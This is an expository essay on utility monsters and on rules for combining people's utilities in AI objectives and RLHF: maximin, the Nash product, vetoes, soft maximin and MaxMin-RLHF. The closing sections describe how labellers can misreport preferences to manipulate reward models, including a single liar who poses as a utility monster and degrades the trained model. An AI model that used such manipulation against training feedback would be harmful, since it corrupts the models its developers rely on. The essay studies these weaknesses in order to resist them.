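Maximin makes the lowest utility as high as possible. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) allows economic inequalities only if they most benefit the people who have least. In the ten-person example at slope 5, maximin gives each ordinary person 10.4 units and the monster 6.4, the same division as the Gini weighting.

| Slope s | Monster's units under the sum | Monster's units under maximin | Everyone's utility under maximin |
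|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 92.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 91 | 6.4 | 32.2 |
| 100 | 99.98 | 0.3 | 33.3 |

Maximin has its own monster, a person who gains very little from each unit. If this person gains 0.01 points per unit, the whole stock would raise them from 0 points to 1. Maximin gives them 99.9 units, and all ten people end up with about 1 point, though the other nine could have had 33.3 points each. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of online posts, names the two monsters after Sesame Street characters. The one that dominates a sum is Cookie Monster, who gets enormous utility from every cookie, and the one that dominates a minimum is Oscar the Grouch, whom almost nothing pleases.

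Maximin also gives everything to a being in agony. If the being's utility is 5y − 500, it gets all 100 units, as Chappell would want. But it would also get all 100 if its utility were 0.01y − 500, even though they would relieve only one point of suffering.

jimrandomh attacked the rule with a case of this kind. If the most tortured person alive would feel slightly better on seeing everyone else tortured, maximin would require it. A commenter named dicktar replied that Rawls was discussing how to distribute resources, and that he refused to trade basic liberties for greater equality. This is a fair defence of Rawls but not of the formula, because a machine that only maximises a minimum has no separate rule about liberties. The formula's one limit is that it never pushes others below the person it is helping.

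Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a powerful AI that would predict how each person rates possible futures on a scale from 0 to 1. His basic design averages these ratings. He also considered maximin, which would use the lowest rating instead, but thought it politically unrealistic because even the most progressive societies don't help only their least contented members.

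Hibbard also found a technical problem with how the minimum handles death. Suppose the person with the lowest rating will die whatever the machine does. If the machine scores the dead at 0, the minimum stays at 0 and every action scores the same. If it drops the dead from the list, it can raise the minimum by letting unhappy people die. In the ten-person example, the death of the person with slope 0.01 would raise the minimum from 1 point to 33.3. An average can score the dead at 0 and still distinguish between actions, because everyone else's rating counts. Hibbard therefore keeps the average but first applies a concave transform to each rating.

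A refinement called leximin breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. With one person dead and fixed at 0, leximin would still divide the stock equally among the nine survivors. It would not help against the grouch, whose utility can always rise a little further.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement with the highest product of their gains. With ten people, the score of a division is

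(10√x)⁹ · s·y = s · 10⁹ · x^4.5 · y.

The slope s is a constant factor here, so it drops out as it did with logarithms. The remaining expression, x^4.5·y, is highest when y = 2x, which gives each ordinary person 9.1 units and the monster 18.2 at any slope. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the effect as a rescaling that reduces the influence of users with very high values.

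The monster gets twice as much as its neighbours because a product depends on percentage gains, and 1 per cent more units raises the monster's utility by 1 per cent but an ordinary person's by only half a per cent. Someone whose utility rose with the twentieth power of the units received would get 82 of the 100. The product therefore protects against a monster whose utility rises in proportion to its units, even steeply, but not against one whose utility rises faster and faster with each unit.

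If the slope truly measures welfare, ignoring it lowers total welfare. At slope 5 the product yields a total of 362 points, compared with 545 under the sum. At slope 100 it yields about a fifth of the possible total.

Moving a person's zero also changes which allocation maximizes the product, though it doesn't affect which one maximizes the sum. If we add 100 points to the monster's utility at slope 5, its share falls from 18.2 units to 1.8. If we subtract 100 points, its share rises to 34.5. Negative utilities cause a worse problem. Two people at −10 have a product of 100, while two people at 5 have a product of only 25, so a machine that multiplied utilities without checking their signs would rank the first pair higher.

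Nash himself set the zero point at the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. This choice suits people who can walk away, but it rewards threats. Suppose the monster can credibly threaten to take 100 points from each of the nine if there is no agreement. Avoiding that loss then counts as a gain for the nine, and the division with the highest product of gains gives the monster 54.8 units instead of 18.2. If failure to agree would instead leave everyone with ten units, no transfer could benefit both sides and the equal split would stand.

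*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, sets each player's zero at the lowest payoff in the game. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 while the other gets 5, and both get 0 if they crash. The sum is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do. The product is higher when both swerve (9 rather than 5), and so is the minimum (3 rather than 1).

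If one person's welfare is stuck at zero, the product of everyone's welfare is zero however well off the others are, just as a dead person can fix the minimum. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) keeps the sum partly for this reason. It studies methods that must prevent any one person's data from having much influence on the result, and a single person with zero welfare would determine the score under either the product or the minimum.

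*GTAlign* (2025) uses a product to train a language model. Its score is √(U·L), where U is the user's welfare and L is a welfare score for the model, so neither side can make up for a zero on the other. The paper derives this formula from a family of rules with an adjustable parameter ρ. For positive utilities and ρ other than zero, these rules rank outcomes by

(Σ uᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The rule is a sum when ρ = 1, approaches the product's ranking of outcomes as ρ approaches 0, and approaches maximin as ρ falls towards minus infinity. In the ten-person example, a monster that gains more utility from each unit of resource receives more resources when ρ is above zero and fewer when ρ is below zero. The product favours neither efficient nor inefficient people.

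Another bargaining rule, from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible utility. Here that fraction is 28.2 per cent, which takes 8 units for each of the nine ordinary people and 28.2 for the monster. The slope has no effect here either, because the rule amounts to maximin after range normalisation.

### Vetoes

A veto lets a person or standard rule out an option without a common unit. jimrandomh considered giving each moral rule a veto over actions and predicted outcomes. If the rules vetoed every option, the machine would shut down, which is usually safe. The approach fails in emergencies such as trolley problems, where every choice is objectionable and there is no time to ask a human.

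Suppose each person in the ten-person example vetoes any division that leaves them with less than 30 points, and the planner chooses the remaining division with the highest total. Each ordinary person needs 9 units to reach 30 points. At slope 5 the monster needs 6, so acceptable divisions exist, and the best of them gives the monster 19 units. The monster still gets only 19 at slope 100, so the veto keeps a steeper slope from increasing its share. But at slope 1.5 the monster needs 20 units. The ten people then need 101 units in total, one more than is available, so every division leaves someone below 30 points and is vetoed.

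More vetoes make deadlock more likely. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this "decision paralysis" in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021). When a machine has many goals, every action may harm at least one of them, so the machine always does nothing. If an action has an independent 5 per cent chance of harming each of 50 goals, the chance that it harms none of them is less than 8 per cent. A person who always wants the opposite of what a neighbour wants could also block every change the neighbour supports.

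Smith and colleagues suggest that the machine ask a human when its cautious rule rejects an action it would have chosen using a sum and it has no other usable plan. Dagon, a commenter on jimrandomh's post, objected to relying on people in this way because many humans aren't friendly either.

### Why a consistent machine ends up with a sum

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the main argument for adding utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from people with different preferences, uses it to justify training a language model on the sum of users' utilities. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the planner's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are positive if the planner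 also prefers whatever helps someone and harms nobody, and equal if it treats everyone symmetrically.

The proof treats each option as a point whose coordinates are the people's utilities. A fair coin flip between two options lies halfway between their points, because each person's expected utility is the average of the two. The planner also maximises expected utility, so its score for the flip must be the average of its scores for the two options. The same holds for every other probability, with a weighted average. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how the options rank.

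A prize that can't be divided shows how the other rules fail. Suppose a machine can give it to Ann or Bob, with a utility of 1 for whoever gets it and 0 for the other. The machine can instead give each of them a consolation worth 0.4. Both would rather flip a coin for the prize, since this gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

If the machine multiplies utilities after the coin lands, either result scores 0, so the flip scores 0 and the consolation scores 0.16. The machine therefore chooses the consolation, although Ann and Bob both prefer the flip. If it instead multiplies their expected utilities before the flip, the flip scores 0.25 and beats the consolation. But when the coin lands and Ann is about to receive the prize, her certain win scores 0, so the machine would choose to flip again. It would pay a small fee for each new flip, without end. Maximin has the same two problems.

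Such a series of trades, each attractive but together a sure loss, is called a Dutch book. In a comment on jimrandomh's post, endoself argued that giving up protection against Dutch books amounts to having no preferences. Sawin argued under the same post that the terms of a machine's objective should be added together. This is Harsanyi's reasoning with each term in place of a person.

Harsanyi's assumptions are easier to defend for people than for terms in an objective. Ann has preferences about coin flips, and a planner that ignores them overrules her. A term that counts bottles delivered has no preferences, so the designer may first decide how much each extra bottle matters. But once the designer has decided how to value gambles on each term, Sawin's argument applies in full.

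Maximizing a product of utilities can give the same division as maximizing a weighted sum whose weights are set afterward. In the ten-person example, the product gives the division that a plain sum would give if the monster's slope were 1.66. Garrabrant proves more generally that if we rescale utilities so that everyone has 1 at the division that maximizes the product, that division also maximizes the sum and the minimum. But the scale depends on the options. When the stock doubles to 200 units, the product gives the same division as a sum with a slope of 1.17, so the monster's effective weight changes with the size of the stock.

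### A defence of leaving the sum

Garrabrant accepts that his approach violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence. He illustrates why with a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice would like to move to Atlanta, and Bob, more strongly, to Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California that he wants badly. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
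|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California is not an option, the product is higher for Boston (4) than for Atlanta (3). But suppose the couple plan before they hear about the job, and multiply their expected utilities. With Atlanta as the fallback if Bob doesn't get the job, Alice's expected utility is 1.4 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 11.5. With Boston as the fallback, the product is only 8.8. They choose Atlanta because Bob already does so well in the likely case that he gets the job.

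Then the offer falls through. If the couple recalculated, they would pay to switch to Boston, and a trader could exploit them. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to the original plan because it was fair to both of them when they made it. If they always do so, they can't lose money to the trader. Following the same rule, the machine would honour the first coin flip instead of flipping endlessly.

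One reader replied that Bob could compensate Alice instead, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant said he was assuming that efficient compensation was impossible. Another objection is that the couple's behaviour fits ordinary expected utility theory if the value they place on Atlanta depends on whether Bob got the offer, but then the value of living there depends on a job Bob never had.

This is harder to accept in a machine than in a marriage. The machine would have to keep weighing possibilities that have been ruled out, and someone would have to decide when its planning began. Even an unlikely possibility can matter. With the utilities above, any chance of California between about 5.6 per cent and certainty makes Atlanta the fallback. A couple can see why it is fair to keep a promise after such a chance has gone, but the people affected by the machine's decisions may never have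 agreed to the plan.

### People who care about one another

Adding preferences raises a problem that adding pleasures doesn't, because people have preferences about each other's lives. Suppose all ten people get 10√x from their own units, so nobody has a steep slope. Nine of them also care as much about the tenth person's utility as about their own consumption, and the tenth cares about nobody else. The tenth person's consumption then counts ten times in the sum, once for the tenth person and once for each of the other nine. The sum is highest when the tenth gets 91.7 units and the others get 0.9 each, which is close to the division that a monster of slope 5 produces.

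Replacing the sum with the product or maximin doesn't help here. Maximizing the product of utilities gives the selfish person 91.9 of the 100 units. Maximin gives that person all 100, because the admirers share in the selfish person's utility and so can never be worse off than that person.

The effect is smaller when concern is spread more evenly. Suppose four of five siblings give each of the others' utilities a weight of 0.1, while the fifth, who is more generous, uses 0.2. Because each sibling's utility depends on the others', and theirs on it, a planner who adds the five utilities gives the generous sibling's personal wishes about 8 per cent less weight than anyone else's. The gap is still about 7 per cent if the siblings care only about each other's personal wishes and not about each other's concern for the rest.

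Some people see nothing wrong with this, because a generous person is already pleased when others do well, so a planner who wants to satisfy preferences can do less for that person directly. Others object that the arrangement rewards selfishness and gives people a reason to stop caring about each other. A designer can avoid the arrangement by counting only people's preferences about their own lives. In the case of the nine admirers, this restores an equal split, but only by ignoring something that nine of the ten people sincerely want.

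### Soft maximin in simulated worlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas looked for a rule between maximin and the sum that gives priority to goals that are going badly without ignoring the others. Their most successful version transforms the value of each goal and then adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Under this formula, each additional unit of gain counts for less, while each additional unit of loss counts for rapidly more. A gain of 4.6 on one goal can offset a loss of 1 on another, but offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of 594, and offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. The formula therefore allows small compromises but in practice rules out large harms.

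Smith and colleagues tested soft maximin in four simple simulated worlds, in which a program carried breakable bottles, carried bottles that it could pick up again, pushed a box, or walked through doors. The program earned a performance reward for finishing the task and an alignment reward that penalised side effects, such as a bottle left on the floor. They compared soft maximin with an earlier method that puts alignment first up to a set threshold. They also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100 to test how bad scaling affected each method.

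The table gives the average combined score during learning, with soft maximin first and the threshold method second. Higher is better.

| Task | Original rewards | Performance reward × 100 | Alignment reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.6 / 2.6 | 5.4 / 2.0 | −4.3 / −0.2 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.4 / 26.4 | 27.1 / 27.4 | 16.4 / 17.0 |
| Box | 11.1 / 10.9 | 10.9 / 9.9 | 3.0 / 10.7 |
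| Doors | 4.3 / 4.5 | 4.9 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 2.1 |

Multiplying the performance reward by a hundred hardly affected soft maximin, although under a sum this could turn the reward into a utility monster. Inflating the alignment reward did much more damage, probably because the exponential exaggerates large penalties. The results don't show whether soft maximin beats a plain sum, because the experiment didn't include one. All the methods performed about equally well after training, so the advantage was in making fewer mistakes during training.

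### Training language models for the worst-off group

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that language models by default tended strongly to favour total welfare when allocating resources. This often produced severe inequality, although social persuasion could easily change the models' strategies. Training that averages people's preferences can disadvantage small groups in a different way. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces this harm to the stage at which developers fit a single reward to everyone.

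*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to this problem. The method first sorts people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then retraining each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it. Next it trains the language model. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

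In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. As the larger group grew to ten times the size of the smaller, the single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70 to 42 per cent.

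The improvement in the finished language model was smaller. For one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. Single-reward training on a ten-to-one mixture scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. Single-reward training on an even mixture, which scored 56.0 and 52.0 per cent, is a fairer comparison because the users behind the MaxMin result were also evenly divided. The test had only 50 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

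Maximin also needs a zero point for each group's rewards, which pairwise choices don't supply. Adding ten points to every reward in one group's model doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off.

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences from that group's data alone, so it has the least data on small groups, which it may most need to help. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) aims to reduce this problem. Its method uses everyone's data to learn the features that groups have in common, then uses each group's own data to learn how much those features matter to that group. In the review task, both groups wanted short answers, and the minority also wanted positive ones. In the mathematics task, both wanted correct answers, but the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted brief ones. The table shows how well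 the answers met the minority's wishes.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF helped most when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics once the minority supplied 15 per cent of the data. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on the groups' true preferences with the same maximin rule, the scores were 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for mathematics. Much of the shortfall therefore came from errors in estimating the groups' preferences, which changing the rule would not correct. A designer can also collect more data where it is most needed. *Who Should We Listen to More?*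 (2026) uses a welfare objective to choose whose feedback to gather, based on how well the existing data serve different kinds of people.

*MPO* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF is also unstable to train, because it balances competing goals, and computationally demanding, because it uses several reward models. *MPO* offers a method that needs less compute and combines preferences in a later processing step. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this kind of training as a research formulation, not mainstream practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls some of the links between these methods and social choice theory unsettled, but says the methods make the rule of combination more explicit.

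More recent work compares each group's welfare with the best that group could get, instead of with other groups' welfare. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) aims to give every group welfare comparable to what it would get from the mixture of answers that suits it best, even when groups overlap. This avoids maximin's problem with the grouch, because a group that can gain little has a low standard to meet. How close every group can come to its best depends on how much the groups' wishes conflict. In the ten-person example, where each person's best result is the whole stock, no division can give everyone more than 28.2 per cent of their best.

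## Complexity and robustness of the repairs compared

The first table sets the repairs side by side in the ten-person example. (Utility in this section measures experienced welfare, except in the parts on misreporting and training feedback, where it measures preference.)

| Repair | Monster's units, slope 5 | Each ordinary person's utility, slope 5 | Monster's units, slope 100 | Each ordinary person's utility, slope 100 | Total welfare, slope 100 |
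|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 91 | 10 | 99.98 | 0.5 | 10,002 |
| Range normalisation, 0 to 100 units | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 300 |
| Variance normalisation, all divisions equally likely | 5.5 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 32.4 | 839 |
| Square root of each utility | 37 | 26.5 | 85.1 | 12.9 | 8,627 |
| Cap of 50 points | 10 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 33.2 | 349 |
| Target of 20 units each | 10 | 31.6 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,285 |
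| Total × (1 − Gini) | 6.4 | 32.2 | 97.3 | 5.5 | 9,777 |
| Log(total) + 5(1 − Gini) | 6.4 | 32.2 | 0.3 | 33.3 | 333 |
| Maximin | 6.4 | 32.2 | 0.3 | 33.3 | 333 |
| Product, or sum of logarithms | 18.2 | 30.2 | 18.2 | 30.2 | 2,090 |
| Soft maximin | 18.5 | 30.1 | 18.7 | 30.1 | 2,137 |
| Equal fractions of each person's best | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 3,078 |
| Veto below 30 points | 19 | 30 | 19 | 30 | 2,170 |

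Max-mean normalisation and the random dictator method give the same division as range normalisation. Sawin's correction for likely errors is not in the table, because its result depends on which errors the designer expects.

At slope 5, the repairs give similar results, each leaving the ordinary people with between 26 and 34 points. At slope 100, the square root and the first Gini formula again give the monster most of the stock, while range normalisation, the cap and maximin give up about 97 per cent of the welfare that the ten could have had. That is a loss only if the reading of 100 is true.

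### What each repair must be told

| Repair | Common unit | Zero for each person | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Yes | No | None |
| Range normalisation | No | No | Each person's best and worst option |
| Variance normalisation | No | No | A probability for every option |
| Square root | Yes | Yes | The shape of the curve |
| Cap | Yes | Yes | The height of the cap |
| Target levels | No | No | A target and a weight for each person |
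| Total and equality | Yes | Yes | A measure of equality, its weight, and a list of whom to compare |
| Product | No | Yes | None |
| Maximin | No | No | Who is worse off than whom |
| Vetoes | Only to rank what survives | No | A threshold for each person, and a fallback if every option fails |

With ten people, setting a common unit requires nine numbers, because one person's scale can serve as the standard. Setting a zero for each person requires ten. The plain sum therefore needs nine numbers, the product needs ten, and the square root or the cap needs twenty.

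Variance normalisation looks far worse, because it needs a probability for each of the about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 whole units among ten people. But assuming that all the divisions are equally likely sets every one of these probabilities. Williamson warns in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023) that counting parameters is only a rough guide to complexity. A wave with three adjustable numbers can fit some data as well as a cubic curve with four, but scientists would still choose the cubic unless they had some reason to expect waves.

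Adding values increases what the designer has to specify fastest. Ghatanathoah's list has five values, including the total and equality. Fixed exchange rates between them would take four numbers, but if the values have diminishing returns, the designer has to describe how the exchange rate changes for each of the ten pairs.

Ordinary training data don't contain much information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The sum of these values is the same for both answers, but the product is higher for the first. If each person makes a single comparison, a designer can't tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split and feels strongly. Under some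 further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the missing information. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time they take to choose gives some indication of how much they care.

### When an added term explains something

A designer might decide that the monster in the ten-person example should get 18.2 units. The product gives that result with no parameters to adjust. A cap of 91 points also gives it, as does range normalisation if the designer measures each person's range from 0 to 36.4 units. The next table shows how many units the monster gets when the case changes.

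| Repair | Slope 5, 100 units | Slope 100, 100 units | Slope 5, 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 18.2 | 18.2 | 36.4 |
| Cap of 91 points | 18.2 | 0.9 | 18.2 |
| Range from 0 to 36.4 units | 18.2 | 18.2 | 118 |

The designer could have tuned the cap or the range to give almost any verdict on the first case, so getting that case right is no evidence for either one.

Statisticians call this problem overfitting, and Williamson explains it with a graph. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can pass through all of them, including the wrong ones, but it usually misses the next point badly. A simpler curve misses some points, but the mistaken ones then stand out. He thinks philosophers run the same risk when they revise a theory to fit every verdict on imaginary cases, because some of those verdicts are probably false. The verdict on Nozick's monster could be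 one of the false ones, if Parfit is right that we can't imagine such a life even dimly.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the argument to ethics. One of her examples is Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end but also accepted the husband's superiority in marriage. A theory that added this superiority as an extra clause would have matched the opinions of Kant's neighbours, but it would also have supported unequal incomes and an unequal public life. She finds the same danger in the literature on trolley problems, where philosophers keep inventing cases and adjusting their principles to match.

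A new term is better if it also gives sensible answers in cases it wasn't designed for. Suppose a designer subtracts 1,000 points whenever one being holds more than half the stock. At slope 5, this cuts the monster's share from 91 units to 50, but at slope 100 the planner accepts the penalty and feeds the monster anyway. If there are two monsters of slope 5 beside the nine ordinary people, the planner can give the monsters 45.5 units each without incurring the penalty. Multiplying the total by 1 − Gini handles the two monsters without any adjustment. Each monster gets 6.2 units, and all eleven people have 31.2 points. But this equality term also has consequences that its supporters may not want, such as giving 98 units to a monster in misery, and a fair test has to count those too.

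Writers disagree about how strongly to prefer simpler moral principles, which bears on whether a designer should prefer a simpler objective. Hanson, in *Why Health is not Special*, argues that the more error we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler our principles should be, and that this could lead as far as utilitarianism. On that view, a designer should distrust the intuition against the utility monster and keep maximizing total utility. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, because a more complex theory may explain more. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, argues that the usual reason for seeking simplicity in ethics assumes that there are moral truths to discover.

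Many designers are trying to record what people want, which may not be simple. But Williamson's reason for simplicity still applies to them, because people also make mistakes when they report what they want. Scientists would test for overfitting by holding back some data, but Powers doubts that ethics has enough reliable judgements to spare any. Designers are in a slightly better position, because a formula gives an answer for any numbers, so they can write down its answers to new cases before asking people for theirs.

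### Five kinds of error

The last part of jimrandomh's post lists five ways a value term can go wrong. A term may be missing (deletion), or one may be included that doesn't belong (insertion). A term or its slope may be far larger than expected (divergence), or every term may contain random error (noise). A value may also apply many more times than the designer foresaw (scaling). He left comparing how combination rules perform under these errors for later work.

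Deletion defeats every repair in the first table. A forgotten person gets nothing, much as omitted features do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and has no veto. An objective that people can fully satisfy does help. If the stock is 300 units and the planner remembers only nine of the ten people, targets of 20 units use up 180 and leave 120 that the planner has no reason to take. With a cap of 50 points at slope 5, 90 units remain. A plain sum, the product and maximin all use the whole 300. jimrandomh would also like designers to specify each value several times from different angles, so that one slip can't delete it, though under a sum the value would then be counted several times.

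The next table covers tests of three other errors. In the first, the monster's true slope is 1 but the planner reads it as 100. In the other two, the slope is 5. The second test adds an eleventh term to the planner's objective that corresponds to no person and has a utility of 0.1√x, a hundredth of an ordinary person's. In the third, a faulty list counts one ordinary person 100 times.

| Repair | True total after the false reading (best possible: 300) | Units wasted on the spurious term | Units for the person counted 100 times |
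|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 104 | 0.0001 | 99.9 |
| Range normalisation | 300 | 10 | 99.9 |
| Square root | 201 | 0.3 | 98.1 |
| Cap of 50 points | 300 | 0.001 | 25 |
| Target of 20 units | 295 | 9.1 | 19.9 |
| Total × (1 − Gini) | 147 | 0.004 | 99.7 |
| Product | 290 | 8.3 | 90.9 |
| Maximin | 300 | 99.7 | 10.4 |
| Veto below 30 points | 289 | No division passes | 22 |

Methods that ignore the size of a term resist false readings well, but they also give too much weight to terms that should hardly matter. Range normalisation and the product count the spurious term as fully as any other. Maximin gives it nearly everything, as it would the grouch, while the plain sum gives it almost nothing. Wang's household-task experiment showed the same weakness in rescaling.

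More of the repairs fail when the planner miscounts people than when a slope is false. Rescaling each copy's utility, or taking its square root, still leaves 100 copies in the total. The equality formula also fails, because the Gini coefficient is calculated over 100 entries at the same level and only nine others. The cap and the target still work because one person can use only a limited number of units, however many times the planner counts that person. Maximin works because repeating a value in a list doesn't change the lowest value.

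A similar miscount happens when developers train reward models. Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual method, given enough data and complete freedom to score each answer, ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 65 per cent prefer B to C. With one version of each answer, A wins 57.5 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 55 per cent. If the language model instead writes C in three slightly different wordings, A wins 58.75 per cent and B wins 60 per cent, so B ranks first even though people's preferences are the same.

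Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. It provably keeps near-copies from shifting the scores much. The designer must supply a measure of how similar two answers are, and a poor measure weakens the protection.

### Noise in a large population

Random error is the one kind for which adding has a clear advantage. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves that a planner with poor readings of everyone's utility, and no idea how to compare one person with another, can still find an option close to the true best total. The planner simply adds the readings. Three conditions must hold:

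- Each person has an unknown conversion factor that turns their utility into comparable units. These factors are independent, average 1, and have a variance no greater than σc².
- The errors in the readings are independent from person to person, average zero, and have a variance no greater than σe².
- For every option, the average of everyone's squared utility stays below a fixed limit, M².

The chosen option then falls more than δ short of the best average with a probability below p, provided that the number of people is at least

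8(M²σc² + σe²) / (pδ²).

In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, σc² is 1 and σe² is 5. With 600,000 people, the planner comes within 0.2 points of the best average 99 per cent of the time.

A utility monster breaks the third condition. Suppose one option is worth 120,000 points to a single being, just enough to raise the average of 600,000 people by 0.2. That being alone brings the mean squared utility to 24,000, far above the limit of 25. Adding ordinary people reduces the monster's effect on the mean, and the formula is satisfied again at about 17 million people. The theorem's guarantee therefore returns only when the population is so large that the monster raises the average by a negligible 0.007 points.

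Pivato also considers a planner who first rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. The monster then breaks the first condition instead, because its steepness ends up in the conversion factor. Suppose each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of a factor of 1,000, and the others' factors are low enough to keep the average at 1. The variance is then about 100, so the planner needs 100 times as many people as with a variance of 1. If the factors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee for a population of any size. The guarantee also fails if the people who favour one option care more, as a group, than the people who oppose it. Pivato says only evidence can show which distributions real societies have.

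The other rules average out less of the noise. Suppose everyone is equally well off and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With ten people, the lowest reading is about 1.5 points too low on average, and with 600,000 it is about 4.8 points too low. A maximin planner would help whoever's reading had the largest downward error. Range normalisation has a similar weakness when there are many options. Someone who is indifferent between 1,000 options would seem to have a range of about 6.5 points, all of it noise, and rescaling would give that noise full weight.

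### People who misreport

So far the errors have been accidents. People also have reasons to introduce them, and each rule invites a different lie.

Ann is one of the nine ordinary people, and the monster's slope is 5. A planner who maximizes the plain sum of utilities gives her 1 unit if she truthfully reports her utility as 10√x. If she claims 100√x instead, the planner gives her 92.6 units, the other eight 0.9 each, and the monster nothing. Her true utility rises from 10 points to 96. Anyone can become the utility monster by exaggerating like this, and the others can displace them only by exaggerating more.

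Range normalisation removes this temptation because it divides out any exaggeration. But it rewards people for hiding strong wishes, since a strong wish reduces the weight of a person's other gains, which is how the star-gazer lost her food. Suppose Ann would also get 300 points from a new concert hall that the planner might build. If she says so, her other gains count for a quarter as much and she gets 0.8 units. If she keeps quiet, she gets 11.1 units, which leaves her 24.5 points better off, and she loses only whatever influence she had over the hall. She should therefore hide the wish unless mentioning it would raise the chance of the hall by more than about 8 percentage points.

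The monster can also gain under range normalisation by pretending to have modest needs, because the method favours people who seem easy to satisfy. It gets nothing if it is honest, but it gets 48 units if it claims that its utility rises in a straight line up to 48 units and then stays flat. Under maximin, people gain by understating their utility. If Ann claims that her utility is only 5√x, her share when the monster's slope is 5 rises from 10.4 units to 31.5.

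Pivato points out that, in an election under range normalisation, a voter's best strategy is to give every option either 0 or 1. The method then becomes approval voting, in which voters mark the options they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins. He shows that in large populations approval voting also chooses an option with nearly the highest total utility, if voters' utilities follow a suitable statistical pattern. For the remaining strategic problems, he relies on economists' results about designing voting procedures that reach the desired outcome with very high probability. Some of the strongest results assume that voters know one another's preferences, which is unlikely for people who rate a chatbot's answers.

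### Strategic feedback in model training

The people who compare answers for a reward model can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the hidden Borda rule gives them a reason to do so. A labeller who wants answer A to win can mark its closest rival as worse than answers they think are terrible. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that paid workers may misreport for money as well as influence. Several proposals pay people to be honest, but this paper looks for a method that needs no payments.

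Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined two training methods meant for people who disagree, maximising average utility and MaxMin-RLHF. They proved that labellers can gain by lying under both. They also showed that, under the first method, one liar can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The liar disagrees with everyone else and pretends to be a utility monster, claiming to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. This works because the method uses the reported intensity without checking it.

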